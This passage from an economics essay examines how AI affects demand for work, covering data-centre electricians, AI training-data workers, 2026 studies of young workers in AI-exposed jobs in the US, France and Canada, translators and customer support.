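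Even a long boom would create few jobs compared with the number that AI could affect. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the American research institute CSIS, estimates in its high scenario that the United States will need about 140,000 additional skilled-trades positions by 2030. The country has roughly 100 million management, professional, sales and office jobs. Losing 1% of them would mean a million fewer jobs, about seven times the CSIS estimate.

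### Robots on building sites

Robots already do some of the repetitive work on building sites. In 2020 the toolmaker Hilti introduced one that drills holes in ceilings by following a digital plan of the building. Electricians and pipefitters still fix the cables and pipes to the ceiling, so the robot automates only part of their work.

Pulling cable, connecting it and finding faults are harder to automate, because the worker has to reach awkward places and deal with differences between the plan and the building. Data centres are easier for robots to work in than houses, because they contain long rows of nearly identical equipment. Builders can also have power and cooling units assembled in factories, where conditions are more predictable.

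In late 2026, data centre developers still fly in electricians and pay for their housing. Developers have plenty of money and a strong reason to hurry, so they would probably use robots if robots could do most of the wiring reliably at a similar cost. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show how long the work will stay manual. High pay helped make the mechanical cotton picker worth developing, and electricians' pay gives robot makers a similar incentive.

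### What data workers do

Developers train AI models partly on examples that people have prepared. The work takes several forms:

- **Labelling.** A worker marks what is in a picture, or whether a piece of text is abusive.
- **Writing answers.** A worker writes a good reply to a question, for the model to imitate.
- **Grading.** A worker compares several replies from a model and ranks them. The developer uses the rankings to train the model towards the kind people prefer.
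- **Designing tasks.** An expert writes a problem and a way to score attempts at it, such as a test or a marking scheme. The model can then practise on the problem many times without a person grading each attempt.

Early data labelling needed many workers with little training. In a 2015 talk, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that almost 50,000 workers from 167 countries helped sort pictures for ImageNet, a collection that became central to image-recognition research. Teaching a language model to follow instructions took far fewer people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers.

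Pay for preparing training data could be very low. In the *Time* article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Billy Perrigo (2023) found that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work.

As models improved, developers began hiring doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers to write harder tasks. In October 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits such experts, said that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total, at an average of over $85 an hour. At that rate, $1.5 million buys about 17,600 hours of work, or 35 minutes a day for each contractor. Even if Mercor paid that much seven days a week, the work would equal only about 3,100 full-time jobs.

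Pay rose from $2 to $85 an hour because developers were hiring different people, often in richer countries, to do different work, so the rise does not mean that labellers became better paid. The growth in expert work may have brought no benefit to a labeller in Nairobi without a professional qualification.

### When AI grades the answers

AI quickly took over some of the simpler data work. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT labelled texts more accurately than online workers on most of the tasks tested, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Developers were also replacing human graders. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model judge which of two replies was less harmful, using a short list of written principles, while people still graded how helpful the replies were.

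In some training, ordinary software does the grading instead of a person or an AI model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers. Software compared its mathematical answers with the correct ones and ran its programs against tests. Somebody still had to supply the problems, but the model could attempt each one many times.

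These methods changed whom developers hired. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 data workers, mostly generalists, while announcing plans to hire ten times as many specialist tutors. Demand for generalists' work fell partly because models could do it, while demand for experts' work rose because models could not yet do it.

The experts' work may not last either, because they are paid to teach models what they know. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, doing a task produces the data that later automates it. This fits data work better than any other case, because a data worker's entire output is training material, while an electrician who wires a building usually leaves little that a robot could learn from. Total demand can still grow if developers keep finding new subjects that models handle badly, but a worker who knows only one subject may have just a few months of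 well-paid work.

### Electricians and data workers

Anyone with an internet connection can compete with a person who labels pictures, whereas a licensed electrician competes with other electricians who can get to the same site. Newcomers can therefore push down a labeller's pay as they did a hand weaver's, and much faster because they don't need a loom. Experts such as doctors are better protected because a medical degree takes longer to earn than an electrician's licence. But a developer that needs a few hundred doctors for a few hours a week can recruit them in many countries, and most already have another income, so a shortage is less likely to last.

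Experts who prepare training data also risk losing work to the models they help train. A lawyer paid to write marking schemes for contract review is helping to train a model that may later reduce demand for the lawyer's main work. Electricians mostly don't face this risk, because they can go on to wire houses after they finish a data centre.

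## Employment records across occupations

Payroll records list electricians and data workers by job title but don't show how they divide their time. Official statistics don't count the hours people spend checking reports or calming angry customers. So to find out whether demand has generally risen for the work AI leaves to people, economists estimate how exposed each job is to AI, compare employment in more and less exposed jobs, and infer what happened to the tasks within them.

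### How researchers measure exposure

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) mainly use ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, half if it would need extra software, and zero otherwise. A job with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three count fully and four count half, scores 50%.

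Other measures use records of what people ask AI to do. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts requests to Claude by task, and by whether the user hands the task over or works through it with the model. These records contain only the tasks that people bring to AI, so they mostly omit the work AI leaves for people.

Neither kind of score shows which task is the bottleneck. Suppose an insurance office spends half its working hours on paperwork, which AI can do, and half on visits to damaged houses. Its score is 50% whether paperwork or visits are holding up claims. If paperwork is the bottleneck, AI would let more claims through and the office would need more visits. If visits are the bottleneck, AI would save clerks' time but add no visits. The score also doesn't measure demand, which in this example depends on the number of damaged houses and would not rise if paperwork became cheaper.

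Scores also go out of date, because Eloundou and colleagues rated what GPT-4-generation models could do. This matters less if the ranking of jobs is still roughly right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure measures, and on each one, employment of the youngest workers fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

The employment data have gaps of their own.

| Kind of record | What it can show | What it misses about a task |
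|---|---|---|
| Payroll and census records | How many people hold a job, their age and their pay | Whether the same job title now covers different tasks |
| Records of hires and departures | Whether jobs go through fewer hires or more exits | What the new recruits do all day |
| Job advertisements | Which skills and tasks employers ask for | Whether they hire anyone |
| Employer surveys | Whether a firm uses AI and how its staff numbers changed | Whether AI caused the change |
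| Logs of AI use | Which tasks people do with AI | Hours on the tasks they do without it |
| Timed observation | Hours spent on each task | Trends in a whole occupation, because the studies are small |

Timing how long workers spend on a task every few years, as studies of radiologists have done, and combining the results with pay data would come closest to measuring demand for that task. The large 2026 studies use the other kinds of records.

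### Young people in exposed jobs

Four studies from the second half of 2026 have shaped the debate. The most detailed is the American payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied hiring in France in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France. Statistics Canada studied youth hiring. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US counted American white-collar jobs, and Axios reported their results under the headline *1m+ missing jobs*.

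| Country | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and in the other three, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% and +10% |
| France | Permanent hires aged 21–29 in the most and least exposed occupations since November 2022 | −28.3% and −7.5% |
| Canada | Young people's hiring in jobs with more and less exposure | Down in both |
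| United States | White-collar jobs and their pre-pandemic trend | 1.5 million fewer than the trend |

#### The American payroll study

The data come from ADP, a payroll company, and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, it would have risen from 100 to 110. Instead, it fell to 89, which is 19% below that level. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

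The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and that likelihood fell at least as much as it did for young people in other jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give several reasons for caution:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. In the firms that the study follows from 2018, the most exposed fifth of jobs lost 18 percentage points of young employment relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves this to 9 points. In the larger set of firms followed from 2021, it falls from 19 to 6, which could be chance.
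- **The pandemic.** Exposed jobs boomed in 2020 and then lost ground, so some of the later fall was a return to normal. That return was complete by November 2022, however, and the decline since then has taken exposed jobs about 17 points below their old position.
- **The sample.** ADP's clients include few very small firms. Between 2022 and 2024, young employment in the most exposed fifth fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll data, but only 2.2 points behind in a large government survey. The survey's margin of error includes zero.

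The education result is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the adjusted figure is better. But AI may be doing the kind of work that people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

A weaker objection is that interest rates caused the 18-point gap, as economists at Google argued soon after the first version of the study came out (Fortune, 2026). Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged, although the adjustment uses older data that mostly reflect manufacturing and construction. The gap also kept growing after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

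The most serious problem is that the payroll results differ from the national survey. If the payroll firms are unusual, the national gap could be much smaller than 19%. However, the survey comparison stops in 2024, before much of the growth in AI use.

#### France and Canada

The French figures cover more than 1,500 occupations. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), hiring of people in their twenties fell 20.8 percentage points more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. The gap shrank with age, to as little as 3.8 points. If young people's hiring in the most exposed occupations had fallen only as much as in the least exposed, it would have been about 29% higher. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

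Hires can fall without the number of jobs falling, although a graduate looking for a first job faces much the same difficulty either way. Suppose an employer with 100 staff normally hires 20 people a year and loses 20. If hires and departures both drop to 14, it still employs 100. Bergeaud and colleagues find that departures have fallen in France, and that firms reporting heavy AI use have about as many employees as other firms. Some of the missing hires may therefore be for posts that never became vacant, but this could explain the gap between occupations only if departures fell more in the exposed ones.

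The Canadian evidence is mixed. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* covers the November study by Statistics Canada. Head Topics reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general cause such as a weak economy. An earlier Statistics Canada study found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of a job's exposure to AI, but more slowly for younger and less educated workers.

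The Bank of Canada instead followed how quickly unemployed people find work. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between people with the highest and lowest AI exposure widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, with almost no difference in how often people lost or left jobs. Both results can be right, since the Bank's figures include unemployed people of all ages. The comparison also starts well before ChatGPT's release, so it includes the effects of the pandemic and other changes after 2019.

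#### The missing white-collar jobs

Burning Glass and RAISE US find that American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They put the total white-collar shortfall at 1.5 million by also counting the 800,000 jobs that the sector would have added if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. They attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

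This is the weakest of the four as evidence about AI, because it relies on a trend line instead of a comparison group. Companies might have cut back anyway after the pandemic hiring boom. April 2023 was also only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised any work around it. The figures do show that white-collar hiring has weakened at a time when, according to the cotton argument, demand for the office work AI can't do should be growing.

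### Whether total employment has changed

Some economists stress that AI has not caused broad job losses. In the ADP firms, total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Others stress the harm to people starting their careers. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* makes both points, describing the effect on total employment as muted so far and the evidence of harm to junior workers as growing.

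These two readings are compatible because young workers are a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of jobs. For the young workers in those jobs, the difference between an 11% fall and a 10% rise is at most about 1.2% of all employment, which ordinary growth can easily hide. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs are also only about 1% of American payroll jobs.

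The remaining view is that it is too early to tell. The French Treasury's review, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect, because the data cover too few years and firms' use of AI is still modest. Brookings describes the research as "in the first inning". Effects as small as those in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario would be hard to detect.

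It is too early to claim either that AI has destroyed jobs across the economy or that it has raised demand for the remaining work. Stable employment in jobs exposed to AI could mean that growth has offset displacement, or that firms have barely changed how they work.

### Jobs exposed in part and jobs exposed throughout

Menaka Hampole and three co-authors tested the mechanism more directly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, a 2025 working paper covering 2010 to 2023. For each job, they measure the average exposure of its tasks to AI and how much that exposure varies from task to task. Two invented jobs with ten tasks each show the difference between these measures.

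| | Exposure of five tasks | Exposure of the other five | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| Job B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Jobs A and B have the same standard exposure score. Hampole and her co-authors found that demand for workers fell as average exposure rose, but that among jobs with the same average, demand was higher where exposure varied more across tasks. Demand should therefore be higher for job A than for job B. Their explanation is that people in job A can move their effort to the five tasks that aren't exposed to AI.

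Job A's advantage suggests that people got more out of the remaining tasks once they had more time for them, as in Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism. Cheaper production alone would not explain it. If exposure means time saved, both jobs need half as many hours per unit of output, so the two-task model predicts the same change in total hours for both.

This is probably the best evidence that partial automation makes the remaining tasks more valuable. But it compares two exposed jobs, and a job like A can do better than B while still losing workers. The data also end in 2023, so most of the AI they cover was narrow systems for prediction and classification. These systems often take over one task without affecting the next. A language model that can draft, check and summarise affects more of a job at once, which makes the job more like B.

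#### Handing work over and working with AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a related test, using the Anthropic index to separate jobs in which people mostly hand tasks to AI from jobs in which they mostly work alongside it. The table shows how much employment changed between November 2022 and June 2026 for each standard deviation higher a job scored on one measure, holding the other measure and overall AI use constant.

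| Age | More handing over | More working with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% (could be chance) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% (could be chance) |
| 41–49 | −0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% (could be chance) | +1.5% (weak evidence) |

Demand for the skilled work that remains appears to have held up in the bottom right of the table. Mid-career and senior employment also grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge people gain through practice, such as how to coach others or resolve conflicts, and this pattern holds after adjusting for education.

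The gains are small, well under 1% a year, and could reflect a hiring freeze rather than higher demand for experienced people's tasks. Higher demand should raise pay, yet base pay has followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same employer, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, while starting pay rose modestly faster for older recruits. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, so they could miss a gain there. So far, the pay evidence gives little support to the idea that AI has made experienced workers scarce.

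### Firms that adopt AI

The cotton argument also predicts that firms using AI will sell more and hire people for the tasks it cannot do. Hampole and her co-authors found something close to this. Firms that took up AI became more productive and employed more people across all occupations, which roughly offset the losses in exposed ones. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that after French firms adopted AI, their sales and employment rose relative to those of other firms. Employment grew where firms used AI for computer security but fell where they used it for administration.

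The French data cover 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT. Both studies are also limited as evidence about total demand, because a firm that becomes more productive may grow by taking customers from a rival. If the rival lays off as many people as the adopter hires, the firm-level result looks excellent even though total employment hasn't changed. Cotton was different because planters' total output grew.

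Evidence since ChatGPT's release is less encouraging, though hardly alarming. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They found no effect on hours or pay by the end of 2024 and could rule out average effects of more than about 2%. Statistics Canada figures in Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* show that almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI reported no change in staff numbers. Signal49's own research found that employers were more likely to cut junior roles because of AI.

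Surveys of firms' employment expectations seem to conflict. In a euro-area survey reported by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively expect faster employment growth. But Genre and Parpais, who analysed a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, find that firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. This may be because growing firms are more likely to invest in AI. They could expect to hire more than their competitors and still think they would have hired even more without AI.

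The French firms also do not expect AI to lower their selling prices much, but the two-task model depends on lower prices. If firms keep their prices unchanged, the saving becomes profit and customers have no reason to buy more, unless AI also improves the product. Competition may force prices down later, as it did for cloth, but until then the first step of the cotton argument does not hold for many of these firms.

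### Translators

In translation, buyers responded but human work still declined. In 2014 eBay introduced machine translation between English and Spanish for searches and product listings. Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu estimate in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* that this raised American sellers' exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America by 10.9%. Far more text was being translated than before, but none of the extra listings needed a translator. The machine's output reached buyers without any human step, whereas cotton had to be picked by hand before it could be ginned.

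*Lost in Translation*, a 2025 paper by Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, compares translators' employment across American regions where people took up Google Translate to different degrees. For each percentage-point rise in the use of machine translation, growth in translators' employment fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate that the country would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. The number of translators did not collapse, and the slowdown mostly predates ChatGPT and the much better translations that language models now produce.

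Pay and the volume of work are harder to measure because many translators are freelance. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer the survey, so the true shares could be lower.

Translators are often left to correct a machine's draft. This takes as much knowledge of the language as translating but less time per page, and any qualified translator can do it. Many people are therefore competing for fewer hours, which resembles hand weaving more than cotton picking. Demand should hold up best where mistakes have serious consequences or the law requires a person. A 2024 federal rule, for example, required American health providers to have a qualified human translator check machine translations of critical texts. Like the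 requirement for radiologists' signatures, such a rule protects the task only while the government keeps it.

### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer support agents at a software company that gave them an AI tool at different times. The tool suggested replies, and the agents decided what to send. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Beginners improved the most, and the best agents gained little.

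SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes payroll data showing that employment has fallen among young customer service representatives since the release of ChatGPT, while the number of older ones has held roughly steady or grown. Employment of the young fell even though employers might be expected to want more beginners if AI makes them better. The tool in the experiment helped a person to answer, but newer systems answer many customers themselves, including the simple questions on which beginners used to learn.

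The other difficulty is that cheaper support creates little new demand, because people contact a company when something has gone wrong. If the number of problems stays the same, a 15% gain in speed means the company needs 13% fewer agents. Some customers give up rather than wait on hold, but this hidden demand is limited.

When AI handles whole conversations, demand has to grow more to make up for the lost human work. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer chats. If the chats left to people take twice as long as the others did, human hours fall by half, and customers would have to get in touch twice as often to restore them.

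Klarna's chief executive said in 2025 that cost cutting had lowered the quality of its service, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. This is demand for the remaining task, and it fits the steadier employment of experienced agents in the payroll data, but the task is only part of a job that had recently been much larger. Salesforce, which sells AI support software, said that year that it had reduced its own support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.
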